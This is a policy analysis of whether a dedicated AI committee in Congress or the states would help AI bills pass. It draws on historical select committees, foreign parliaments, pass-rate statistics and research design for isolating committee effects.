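Suppose a select committee that can't report bills spends a year on frontier AI and recommends that developers let outside experts test their models before release. If a senator turns the recommendation into a bill, the Senate still refers it to a standing committee, probably Commerce. The chair of that committee can rewrite or ignore the bill, whatever the select committee recommended.

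The select committee wouldn't strengthen its claim to jurisdiction over time either, because a committee that can't receive bills never builds the precedents that King describes. Commerce, Judiciary and the others would keep all their existing claims.

The new committee could still affect the outcome by drawing attention, as critical hearings on nuclear power did in the 1970s. A year of hearings on AI accidents could make it embarrassing for a chair to hold up a bill. But the hearings also give a reluctant chair a respectable excuse to wait for the final report.

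Forming a committee with full powers is harder, partly because of the votes it requires. The House can change its rules by simple majority. In the Senate, ending debate on a resolution takes 60 votes, or two-thirds of those voting if the resolution amends the standing rules. Hickenlooper wrote that Democrats could hold as many as 56 seats, so they would need at least four Republican votes to reach 60. A joint committee needs the agreement of both chambers. The existing chairs, who have the most to lose, can also vote on any of these changes.

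### Forums, a roadmap and a task force

Congress had already tried to develop AI legislation outside its committees without taking away any of their jurisdiction. In June 2023, Schumer, then majority leader, announced that he would develop AI legislation and hold "insight forums" to supplement committee hearings, according to APS News' *Congress Scrambles to Steer AI Development* (2023). He led the effort with Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana.

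The senators started with three closed briefings for colleagues that summer. Rounds hoped to make senators comfortable enough with AI that "it's not a boogeyman". Schumer expected each committee to advise on how AI affected its own jurisdiction, and in July he predicted a package within "months", as Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer* reported. At the nine forums, held from September to December, executives, researchers, union leaders and civil rights advocates spoke privately to senators. Critics, including Elizabeth Warren, complained that the public couldn't watch.

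In May 2024, the four senators, calling themselves the Senate AI Working Group, published a 31-page roadmap, much of it addressed to the standing committees. They asked committees to consider AI alongside other emerging technologies and keep consulting outside experts, and they encouraged the Appropriations Committee to keep working on research funding. The forums had no power to write a bill, so after nearly a year legislation was again up to the standing committees, though senators were better informed.

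The Commerce Committee, chaired by Maria Cantwell, then approved a group of AI bills on July 31, 2024. The Future of AI Innovation Act would have given a permanent legal basis to the government's AI Safety Institute, which tested advanced models. The CREATE AI Act would have set up shared computing power for academic researchers. The Senate voted on neither before the Congress ended in January 2025. The best-known bill from the group that the Senate did pass was the TAKE IT DOWN Act on sexual deepfakes. It passed the Senate in December 2024 and became law after its sponsors reintroduced it.

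The episode weakens the case for a new committee. The committee with the main claim to jurisdiction over AI had approved the bills, and the majority leader was the Senate's most prominent advocate of AI legislation. The bills ran out of floor time in an election year, in a chamber where one senator can block quick passage by unanimous consent. Bills from an AI committee would have faced the same obstacles.

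The House chose a task force in February 2024, when Speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries appointed twelve members from each party, with Jay Obernolte as chair and Ted Lieu as co-chair. It could only meet experts and write a report. Its December 2024 report made 89 recommendations and favoured sector-specific rules overseen by existing agencies over one general AI law.

In June 2023, Rep. Ted Lieu proposed a National AI Commission, but Congress didn't create it. The commission would have had 20 experts, ten chosen by each party, and published three reports over two years. Its members would have come from computer science, industry, labour, government and civil society, according to an article on the website of Lieu's office (2023).

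Obernolte and Lieu's work on the task force made them two of the best-informed members of the House on AI, but it didn't give either of them a committee to chair. In 2026, Obernolte's FRONTIER Act was waiting for action by a committee that another member chaired, and Lieu led Democrats who objected to the draft it came from. During their year of cooperation, they had agreed on many small measures but not on preemption, which later divided them.

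### Climate and homeland security

Speaker Nancy Pelosi created the House's first climate select committee in 2007, and Markey, then a House member, chaired it. John Dingell chaired Energy and Commerce, which had jurisdiction over air pollution. He represented the Detroit area and distrusted the project, joking that such committees were about as useful as feathers on a fish. Pelosi agreed with him that the new committee could investigate and make recommendations but would have no authority over bills.

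Markey's committee held many hearings and subpoenaed the Environmental Protection Agency, but the major climate bill of that period came out of Energy and Commerce. Henry Waxman had defeated Dingell for the chair of Energy and Commerce in November 2008, and that change did more for the bill than the creation of Markey's committee. Waxman and Markey wrote the bill together, and Markey's part in it depended on his seat on Energy and Commerce, where he led the energy subcommittee. The House passed the bill 219–212 in June 2009, but the Senate never took it up.

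The argument returned in 2018, when young activists and Representative-elect Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez called for a select committee to draft a Green New Deal. Frank Pallone, who was about to chair Energy and Commerce, thought the existing committees could do the job. Pelosi created a weaker panel than the 2007 one, without subpoena power. It published a long plan in 2020, and by its own count hundreds of its recommendations later became law. That count doesn't distinguish ideas the panel introduced from ideas that were already popular with Democrats. Republicans closed both climate committees when they took control of the House in 2011 and 2023. Pallone is likely to chair Energy and Commerce again in January, and an AI committee with real powers would take more authority from him than from almost anyone else.

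The outcome was different for homeland security because House leaders gave a select committee a bill to write. In June 2002, President George W. Bush proposed merging 22 agencies into one department. A dozen House committees had jurisdiction over the subject, so the House formed a nine-member select committee under Majority Leader Dick Armey. The standing committees had a few weeks to submit recommendations, and Armey's committee then wrote the version that went to the floor. The House passed it in July, and Bush signed the final law in November.

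The committee that followed in 2003 to oversee the department fared worse. Several of its members chaired standing committees with their own claims on the subject and had little wish to strengthen a rival. In 2004, the commission investigating the September 11 attacks counted 88 committees and subcommittees that the department's leaders had to answer to, and urged each chamber to choose a single one to oversee it. The House made the committee permanent in 2005 but left immigration policy with Judiciary and most Coast Guard matters with Transportation and Infrastructure. Department officials were still complaining about the number of committees a decade later.

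The 2002 committee produced a law in five months. It had a deadline, a leader who wanted the result, a president who had asked for it, and a country that had been attacked nine months earlier. A frontier AI bill in 2027 could have a deadline and a leader who wants it passed. But President Trump has opposed controls on AI companies, and the AI incidents of 2026 alarmed many people but had far less effect than September 11.

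### State AI committees and a finding that isn't there

States have far more experience with AI committees than Congress does. Ahead of the 2024 sessions, eight states had dedicated AI study groups and eleven more had assigned the work to a standing committee or an agency, according to MultiState's *AI Study Committees Emerge Across States Ahead of Legislative Session*. By February 2025, 34 states were studying AI, according to a later caption on the firm's map.

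Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, found AI committees in 31 states. They ran up to 64 web searches for each state, combining terms such as "general assembly", "artificial intelligence" and "task force", and read the top ten results of each search until they found a committee. They counted committees that legislatures or governors had set up for AI and older ones that had taken it on. States have no common definition of an AI committee, so a small difference between the two counts is unsurprising. Only 18 of the 31 states had published a report.

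The reports gave more weight to AI's benefits than to its risks, and their discussion of risks tended to be brief and vague. A state that sets up an AI committee may be looking for ways to attract industry, so advocates of regulation can't assume the committee will support them.

Migineishvili and colleagues also cite Parinandi and colleagues as having found that states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. If true, this would be the best available evidence for creating an AI committee.

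The original study doesn't support this claim. In the first of two analyses, Parinandi and colleagues examined when states adopted their first AI law. For each state and year, they compared adoption with factors such as unemployment, inflation, income, education, the size of the economy, party control and what neighbouring states had done. The factors they describe don't include whether the state had an AI committee. They found that states were less likely to adopt AI laws when unemployment or inflation was high, and weaker evidence that states under full Democratic control were more likely to adopt them.

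The confusion probably comes from their second analysis, in which members of the committee with jurisdiction were more likely to vote for consumer protection bills. That committee would usually be an ordinary standing committee, such as judiciary or commerce. The finding is about how members of existing committees vote once a bill reaches a vote, so it isn't a comparison of states with and without an AI committee.

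Another problem is that the data end in August 2022, before ChatGPT appeared and before most states had formed the committees that Migineishvili and colleagues counted. Some of the early laws in the data, including ones in Alabama and Illinois, also created study committees themselves, so a careless comparison could count the same law as both cause and effect.

Even a study with the right variable would struggle to show that forming a committee causes laws to pass, because a legislature that worries about AI is more likely to do both. A better test would compare similar states before and after one of them formed a committee, and would separate bodies that only study AI from those that can handle bills. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

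Experience in Texas and Colorado suggests a plausible mechanism. Giovanni Capriglione led the Texas House's select committee on AI before he chaired the standing committee that approved his AI bill, and the working group behind Colorado's 2026 rewrite met outside the committees. In both states, people learned about the subject in one group and used that knowledge in another, where they had a vote.

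### Four other parliaments

Other legislatures have faced the same problem with stronger tools for solving it, and the results vary.

**European Union.** In 2020 the European Parliament created a special committee on AI, chaired by the Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache, with 33 members and no power over legislation. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the standing committees argued until December over which would lead work on it. The internal market committee (IMCO) had a claim because the act regulates products, and the civil liberties committee (LIBE) had one because the act also regulates matters such as police use of facial recognition.

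The leaders of the political groups had the two committees work jointly, each with its own lead negotiator. Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, represented IMCO, and Tudorache represented LIBE. Three other committees kept control of particular articles. Members proposed more than 3,000 amendments. The joint committee approved its text in May 2023 by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, and Parliament passed the final law in March 2024.

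The eight months spent on the dispute were a real loss, but a modest part of a process that took nearly three years. The outcome made opponents of police facial recognition and defenders of industry bargain inside one committee. In Congress, they could sit on separate committees and each report their own version of the bill. The European Parliament also has an advantage that no US committee reform would provide, because the Commission drafts the bill and the national governments expect an answer.

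The science and communications committee of South Korea's National Assembly had 19 AI bills before it in 2024. It merged them into a single text and dropped the originals, as Korean committees routinely do when several members propose laws on the same subject. The Assembly passed the resulting AI Basic Act on December 26, 2024, three weeks after President Yoon Suk Yeol's failed declaration of martial law, and the act took effect in January 2026.

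A single committee producing a single text is weak evidence for undivided jurisdiction, because the same arrangement had already failed to produce a law. In February 2023, the equivalent committee in the previous Assembly also combined several AI bills, and the result expired with that Assembly in May 2024. Civil society groups had objected to its principle of allowing AI products first and regulating them afterwards, which the later text dropped.

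Under its rules, Brazil's Chamber of Deputies automatically forms a separate special committee for each bill that more than three committees would otherwise have to review on its merits. At least half the special committee's members must come from those committees, and it dissolves after reporting the bill.

In 2023, Brazil's Senate formed a temporary committee on AI to work on a bill from the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco. The committee approved the bill on December 5, 2024, and the Senate passed it five days later, about sixteen months after the committee was formed. Having a dedicated committee in the Senate didn't speed up the Chamber, which set up its own special committee in 2025 and had not voted by the end of that year.

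Canada's government introduced Bill C-27 in June 2022. It combined a new consumer privacy law with the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems. New Democrats obtained a separate vote on the AI part when the House of Commons debated the bill in principle, but the whole bill still went to the industry committee in April 2023.

The committee began hearing witnesses that autumn, while the minister announced large changes to the AI part. It began voting clause by clause in spring 2024 and stalled on the privacy provisions. On January 6, 2025, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament prorogued, which ended the session and killed every unfinished government bill. The committee had not yet reached the AI provisions.

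| Legislature | Who handled the AI bill | Time in committee or before it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European Parliament | Two standing committees voting together | Eight months of dispute, then seventeen months of work | Law in 2024 |
| South Korea | One standing committee, which merged 19 bills | Less than a year | Law, in force since January 2026 |
| Brazil, Senate | A temporary committee | About sixteen months | Passed the Senate, then waited in the Chamber |
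| Canada | One standing committee | Twenty months | Died in January 2025 |

Canada had the simplest committee jurisdiction of the four but the worst outcome. When a single committee handles a bill, it may take up whatever the sponsor packaged with the AI provisions before it reaches them. The successful European and Korean efforts also had a majority that settled on the main terms before the session ran out, which Canada lacked. None of the four is a close guide to Congress, because governments in parliamentary systems control the timetable more tightly than any US leader does.

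### What to ask for in January 2027

An advocate who wants a new AI committee should first identify what is blocking the bill. If several committees claim it and each is willing to act, the European and 2002 models fit. Leaders could set a deadline for each committee and have a small panel merge the texts. Chairs can accept this more easily because it doesn't permanently change anyone's jurisdiction. But the leaders would choose the few members who write the final draft, and those members may trade away the provision that mattered most to the sponsor.

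If members don't understand the subject, a study committee is enough, and who sits on it matters more than what powers it has. Markey, Tudorache and Capriglione each led a panel that couldn't report a bill, and each later helped write a major one from a standing committee. Obernolte also led such a panel, the House task force, but the bill he sponsored fell under the jurisdiction of a committee whose chair had other plans. A select committee made up of members of Commerce, Judiciary and Banking would have a better chance of passing its conclusions on to the committees that vote. But those members may also protect their home committees' jurisdiction, as the chairs on the homeland security panel did.

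No committee structure can make up for a lack of votes. In 2011, Congress created a joint select committee on the budget deficit, with members from both chambers and both parties, a deadline, and a guarantee that each chamber would vote on its bill without amendments or a filibuster. The twelve members still couldn't agree on a bill, and the committee expired. An AI committee could split in the same way over preemption of state AI laws.

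A committee with real power is easier to create in the House, where a majority can do it in the rules it adopts on January 3 or by a later resolution, as in 2002 and 2007. Yet nearly all of the public campaign in 2026 took place in the Senate, where a minority can block such a resolution. Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, will also need Pallone and the other chairs to cooperate on everything else his party has promised to investigate and pass.

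## Judging whether the committee decided the outcome

The senators who want a new AI committee think the existing ones are holding back AI legislation. This is hard to show for any particular bill. Most state bills never become law, and many end in a committee because that is where bills wait. A bill that died in a judiciary committee might have died in a technology committee too.

### How often AI bills pass

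About a fifth of state AI bills became law in 2025 by one count, and closer to an eighth by another. The first figure comes from *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025), which used a Vanderbilt University database of 1,065 bills active that year, of which governors had signed 219 by August. The second comes from MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*. The two lists use different definitions of an AI bill, so anyone quoting a success rate should name the list.

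For context on those figures, Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn's *Six Years of Proposed AI Legislation Across the US States* analyses lists kept by NCSL, and Quorum's *2025 State Legislative Trends Report* (2025) covers state bills on every subject.

| Bills counted | Bills | Became law | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State AI bills, 2025 (Vanderbilt database) | 1,065 | 219 | 21% |
| State AI bills, 2025 (MultiState) | 1,208 | 144 | 12% |
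| State AI bills, 2019–2024 (Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn) | 888 | 142, including 15 "adopted" measures | 16% |
| General AI rules for private organisations, to July 2025 (Winters and Weiland) | 56 | 6 | 11% |
| All state bills, January–June 2025 (Quorum) | 130,120 | 15,951 | 12% |

The 2026 figures are incomplete. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) counted 109 AI laws in 29 states by July 1, compared with 121 laws by the same date in 2025. California has since added several more, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The number of bills is less certain. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026) listed 1,561 by March, while Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) cited an NCSL figure of just over 800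 for the same month. The 109 laws are 7 percent of the larger number and about 14 percent of the smaller.

The rate for all bills varies widely by state. In *2026 State Session Recap Report*, van Erven (2026) found a median of 19.5 percent as of August 17, with Minnesota at 1.1 percent and Colorado at 69.7 percent. She also notes that 25 states carry bills over from the first year of a session to the second, so a bill that looks dead in December of an odd-numbered year may pass the following spring.

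The right comparison for an AI bill is therefore other bills in the same state. In New York, 3 of 128 AI bills passed from 2019 to 2024, but most bills there fail, and the state enacted only 8.9 percent of all those introduced in 2025. In Colorado, DU CAID, which tracks the state's AI legislation, counted 38 core AI bills from 2021 to early 2026, of which 13 became law. Excluding the nine that legislators had only just introduced, 45 percent became law, a high rate for most states but well below Colorado's usual rate.

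Congress passes a far smaller share of its bills, 1.1 percent in 2024 according to FiscalNote's *2024 State Sessions Recap* (2024). Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn report that members introduced more than 150 AI bills in 2023 and 2024 and that none became law. At that rate, 150 bills would produce fewer than two laws, so passing none isn't strong evidence that AI bills have a special problem with committees.

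### Two committees that make no difference

In this invented example, a legislature sends 100 AI bills to its technology committee and 100 to its judiciary committee. The technology committee gets 80 bills that set up studies and 20 that regulate companies, while the judiciary committee gets 20 study bills and 80 regulatory bills. Study bills pass 35 percent of the time and regulatory bills 10 percent, whichever committee has them.

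| Committee | Study bills that pass | Regulatory bills that pass | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technology | 28 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 30 of 100 |
| Judiciary | 7 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 15 of 100 |

The technology committee appears twice as favorable to AI bills, though neither committee has any effect. A standard significance test wouldn't reveal this mistake, because it can't show whether the committees or the bills caused the gap. It would correctly indicate a real difference between the two groups of bills, since a gap this wide would occur only about once in a hundred tries if both groups had the same chance of passing.

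Pass rates for actual AI bills differ by subject in the same way, though less sharply. In the data from Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn, 36 of 169 bills on studies and task forces passed (21 percent), compared with 23 of 264 on private companies' use of AI (9 percent). At those rates, the technology committee in the example would pass about 19 percent of its bills and the judiciary committee about 11 percent. A bill can belong to more than one category, so these figures are only a rough guide to the size of the problem.

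Deepfake bills would bias the comparison in the opposite direction. MultiState classed 67 of the 144 AI laws of 2025 as deepfake measures, and only 28 as specific mandates on private developers or users of AI. Many deepfake laws create crimes or grounds for lawsuits, which are judiciary subjects. A judiciary committee could have a good record on AI bills because it receives so many deepfake bills, and still be a bad place to send a bill on hiring software.

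Differences in the bills that committees receive can also hide a committee's real effect, just as they can hide the harm that extra committees do to shared bills. A judiciary committee that blocked half of its promising bills could have the same passage rate as a technology committee whose bills were half as likely to pass in any committee.

Sorting bills by type solves only part of this problem. A well-connected sponsor is more likely to get the referral she wants and also more likely to pass the bill. Unless the researcher measures those connections, she will attribute their effect to the friendly committee.

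### What else stops a bill

**Urgency.** Adler and Wilkerson (2013), in *Agenda Setting in a Problem-Solving Legislature*, argue that a bill's subject is crucial to its progress in Congress. Congress must take up some issues because a programme is about to expire or an outside event requires a response. Floor time is scarce, so these issues crowd out others. A member with many successful bills may be renewing programmes that Congress would have renewed anyway.

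Committees are harder to rank because the Armed Services committees have a defence bill that passes every year, while the House Science Committee has nothing similar. Few AI bills are compulsory, but Colorado's 2026 rewrite came close because the 2024 act was weeks from taking effect.

Committees introduced 126 of the 129 bills that became law in Kansas in 2025, and individual legislators introduced the other three, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Summary of Legislation 2025* (2025). We can't calculate how much worse the odds were for individuals' bills without knowing how many of the 707 bills introduced were theirs, but a Kansas legislator with an AI bill should probably ask a committee to introduce it. In Texas and Connecticut, the members who got AI laws passed chaired the committees that heard them, which makes it hard to separate the sponsor's influence from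 the committee's.

**Party control.** Winters and Weiland found that 62 percent of the 2025 laws came from states that Donald Trump won in 2024, although those states had only 42 percent of the bills. About 30 percent of bills became law there, compared with 13 percent elsewhere. States differ widely in how many of their bills they pass on any subject, so this gap doesn't show that Republicans like AI legislation more. New York and Illinois, which had the most AI bills, pass fewer than one in ten of all their bills, while Utah and North Dakota pass more than half. Babwah Brennen compared whole states in 2026 and found that party made little difference. About 61 percent of states under full Republican control had enacted an AI law by July, as had 69 percent of those under full Democratic control. Party matters more for content. Democratic states have passed the laws on frontier models, and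 Republican bills on chatbots are more likely to have strong age checks and parental controls.

According to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, OpenAI opposed earlier state bills on frontier models but endorsed one in Illinois that required outside audits, which California's and New York's laws did not. Illinois legislators passed it. The endorsement may have helped, or OpenAI may have seen that the bill was going to pass and endorsed it to seem cooperative. Either way, anyone comparing Illinois with a state where a similar bill failed would have to account for the change in the industry's position before crediting the committee.

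A bill that "died in committee" may have passed its policy committee and then died in a fiscal committee, which reviews its cost, as California's SB 1248 did. A researcher has to record which committee stopped it.

A governor or president, rather than a committee, can decide a bill's outcome. Engine's *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork* describes Virginia's HB 2094 and Connecticut's SB 2 as similar bills on high-risk AI. Virginia's passed the legislature in February 2025, while Connecticut's never got a House vote. Both failed because of a governor's objection, and how far each bill got depended mostly on when legislators learned of it. The difference therefore doesn't show that Virginia's committees were friendlier.

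### Comparisons that could isolate the committee

Referring bills to committees at random would show whether the committee decided the outcome, but leaders don't do that, so researchers have to look for cases where the committee changed and everything else stayed as similar as possible.

Companion bills are the easiest comparisons to find. If two chambers send identical bills to different types of committee and the results differ, the committee might be the reason, but the chambers also differ in leaders and party balance. Companion bills can more easily rule out the committee as the reason than confirm it. The DEFIANCE Act went to a judiciary committee in both chambers of Congress, but only the Senate has passed it, so jurisdiction can't be the reason for the difference.

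Similar bills in different states provide a larger sample. Chatbot bills are currently the best candidates, because legislators introduced more than 100 in 2026 and most of the new laws build on those California and New York enacted in 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) organises the main provisions of the bills that are advancing. A researcher could add the bills that did not advance, record which committee received each bill, and compare the outcomes of bills with nearly the same text.

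Even this sample might be too small. If one type of committee halved a bill's chance of passing, from 20 percent to 10, a researcher would need about 200 similar bills in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The 56 general private-sector bills of 2025, six of which passed, are far too few. Counting bills that get out of committee would help, because more bills clear a committee than become law, and the committee affects that step more directly.

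When leaders move a bill from one committee to another midway through a session, the text and the sponsor usually stay the same, but the reason for the move may also affect the outcome. A Speaker might re-refer a bill to rescue it from a hostile chair, or to bury it. Moves that correct clerical mistakes are better evidence because they have nothing to do with the bill's prospects, but there are probably too few of them for statistical analysis.

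When a failed bill is reintroduced in a later session and succeeds in a different committee, the change of committee may not have affected the outcome. *Getting Support from your Colleagues* (2025), a study of reintroduction in the US House, argues that members are more likely to bring back bills that had many cosponsors, and that they give extra weight to support from their own party and from the committee that received the bill. Reintroduced bills therefore tend to be stronger than the average failed bill.

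A change of chair can show how much depends on one person. The best test is a chair who leaves on a fixed schedule, such as under a term limit, while the same party keeps control. A researcher would compare the committee's handling of a subject before and after the change, alongside a committee that kept its chair over the same period. Henry Waxman's defeat of John Dingell in 2008 is a weaker test. Democrats held the House before and after, and it soon passed a climate bill, but a new president who wanted a climate law took office two months after Waxman won. January 2027 will be a worse test still, because the majority, the Speaker and most of the agenda will change along with the chairs.

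Referral rules that leave little discretion, such as the $150,000 threshold for the California Assembly's suspense file, allow the clearest comparisons. A bill estimated at $160,000 is probably much like one estimated at $140,000, except that it has to survive the suspense hearing. If bills just above the threshold fail much more often than bills just below it, the process is a likely cause. Sponsors can trim a bill to get under the threshold, though, so the researcher would have to check for an unusual cluster of estimates just below $150,000. The comparison would also measure only the effect of the fiscal process, which applies to bills in every policy area.

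Changes to a chamber's rules are useful too. A researcher could compare House insurance bills before and after they moved to the Financial Services Committee in 2001, using bills on a subject that stayed in the same committee as a control. Adler and Wilkerson (2008) argued in *Intended Consequences*, against King, that such reforms did change which committees controlled which issues. If they are right, the date of a reform is a good place to look for the effect of a change in committee.

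"Became law" is a crude measure of success in any comparison. *Legislation and Perception Changes in Congressional Bills* argues from experience on Capitol Hill that passage of a member's own bill is often a poor sign of whether the office got what it wanted. Offices often have to choose between a bill they can claim as their own and getting the policy into law by another route. Congress also now passes fewer, longer laws. Adler and Wilkerson's *Congress and the Politics of Problem Solving* puts the average at about 750 laws per term in the 1940s and 1950s and about 450 in the 1990s and 2000s, while the text grew from around 2,600 pages per term to well over 6,000. More of what becomes law is now part of a large bill. Even if every word of the three chip bills of 2026 became law in the defence act, they would be missing from a list of bills that passed under their own numbers and so would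 count as failures.

### What researchers have measured so far

No published study isolates the effect of referral on the fate of AI bills.

Several groups have coded AI bills by subject. University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* sorts more than a thousand bills by theme, with public-sector governance the largest at 223. AEI's *More than 1000 AI Bills Later* compares states across the five most common topics. New York considered 76 bills and passed few, while Texas considered 41 and enacted more than a quarter. These datasets can supply the bill types for a good comparison, but they would also need each bill's committee, its sponsor's position, and the date of each stage, all of which legislatures publish.

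Studies that come closer to committees have other limits. Parinandi and colleagues analysed floor votes, which leaves out bills that died in committee. Jacobson and colleagues chose only enacted laws for their case studies, partly to explain agreement between the parties. That choice is defensible for that purpose, but successes alone can't show what kills bills, because a framing tactic that appears in every successful case might appear just as often in the failures.

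General research on Congress and the states supports the weaker claim that procedure matters. Anzia and Jackman's work on hearing rules, for example, is about whether committees can block bills at all. For AI legislation, the evidence on the narrower question of whether one committee would have blocked a bill that another would have passed is a handful of case histories.

### Checking a claim that a turf fight killed a bill

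Journalists and disappointed sponsors often blame a bill's failure on a fight over committee jurisdiction, and sometimes they are right. In 1999 the House Judiciary and Commerce committees each approved its own bill on copying from databases, with different interest groups behind each version, and neither reached a floor vote. A jurisdictional fight appears in the record like this, as two active committees with incompatible texts. But the interest groups' disagreement might have stopped the legislation even if only one committee had handled it.

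A jurisdictional dispute between committees doesn't have to stop a bill. *Resolving House Committee Jurisdictional Disputes* (Oleszek 2007) surveys the ways the House can settle one. If leaders could have used these methods and didn't, the dispute is at most half of the explanation for the bill's failure.

| Question | Points to a turf fight | Points elsewhere | Where to look |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
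| Where did the bill stop? | In a committee, while another committee was claiming the subject | On the floor, in the other chamber or on the governor's desk | The legislature's action history |
| Did a second committee assert its claim? | A rival bill, a request for referral, a letter reserving jurisdiction | A letter waiving the claim | Committee reports, the *Congressional Record* |
| What did the chairs disagree about? | Who would write the bill or which agency would run it, with similar texts otherwise | Preemption, liability or cost | Competing drafts, markup transcripts |
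| Did leaders try to settle it? | They set a deadline or named a negotiator, and the chairs still refused | They never used the powers they had | Referral deadlines, leaders' statements |
| Could the bill have passed the floor? | Broad sponsorship and no veto threat | A split majority or a hostile executive | Cosponsor lists, votes on similar bills, veto messages |
| How did similar bills do with only one committee? | Clearly better | About as badly | LegiScan, state bill trackers |
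| What happened to the text? | It passed after sponsors removed the part that the second committee claimed | It passed whole in another bill, or nobody revived it | A comparison with later laws |

The first two questions are enough to reject many claims quickly, including the claim that rivalry over jurisdiction stopped the FRONTIER Act. The third is harder to answer because a chair can have mixed motives.

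Who makes the claim also matters. A sponsor who blames a jurisdictional fight avoids saying that the bill lacked votes, and a party leader who blames one avoids taking a position on the policy. A staff member of the committee that supposedly blocked the bill is more credible when she admits there was a fight than when she denies it.

Much of the best evidence, such as the emails in which chairs bargain, stays private for decades. The National Archives generally opens House committee records after 30 years and Senate records after 20, so historians may learn why the AI bills of 2026 stalled too late to help the bills' sponsors.
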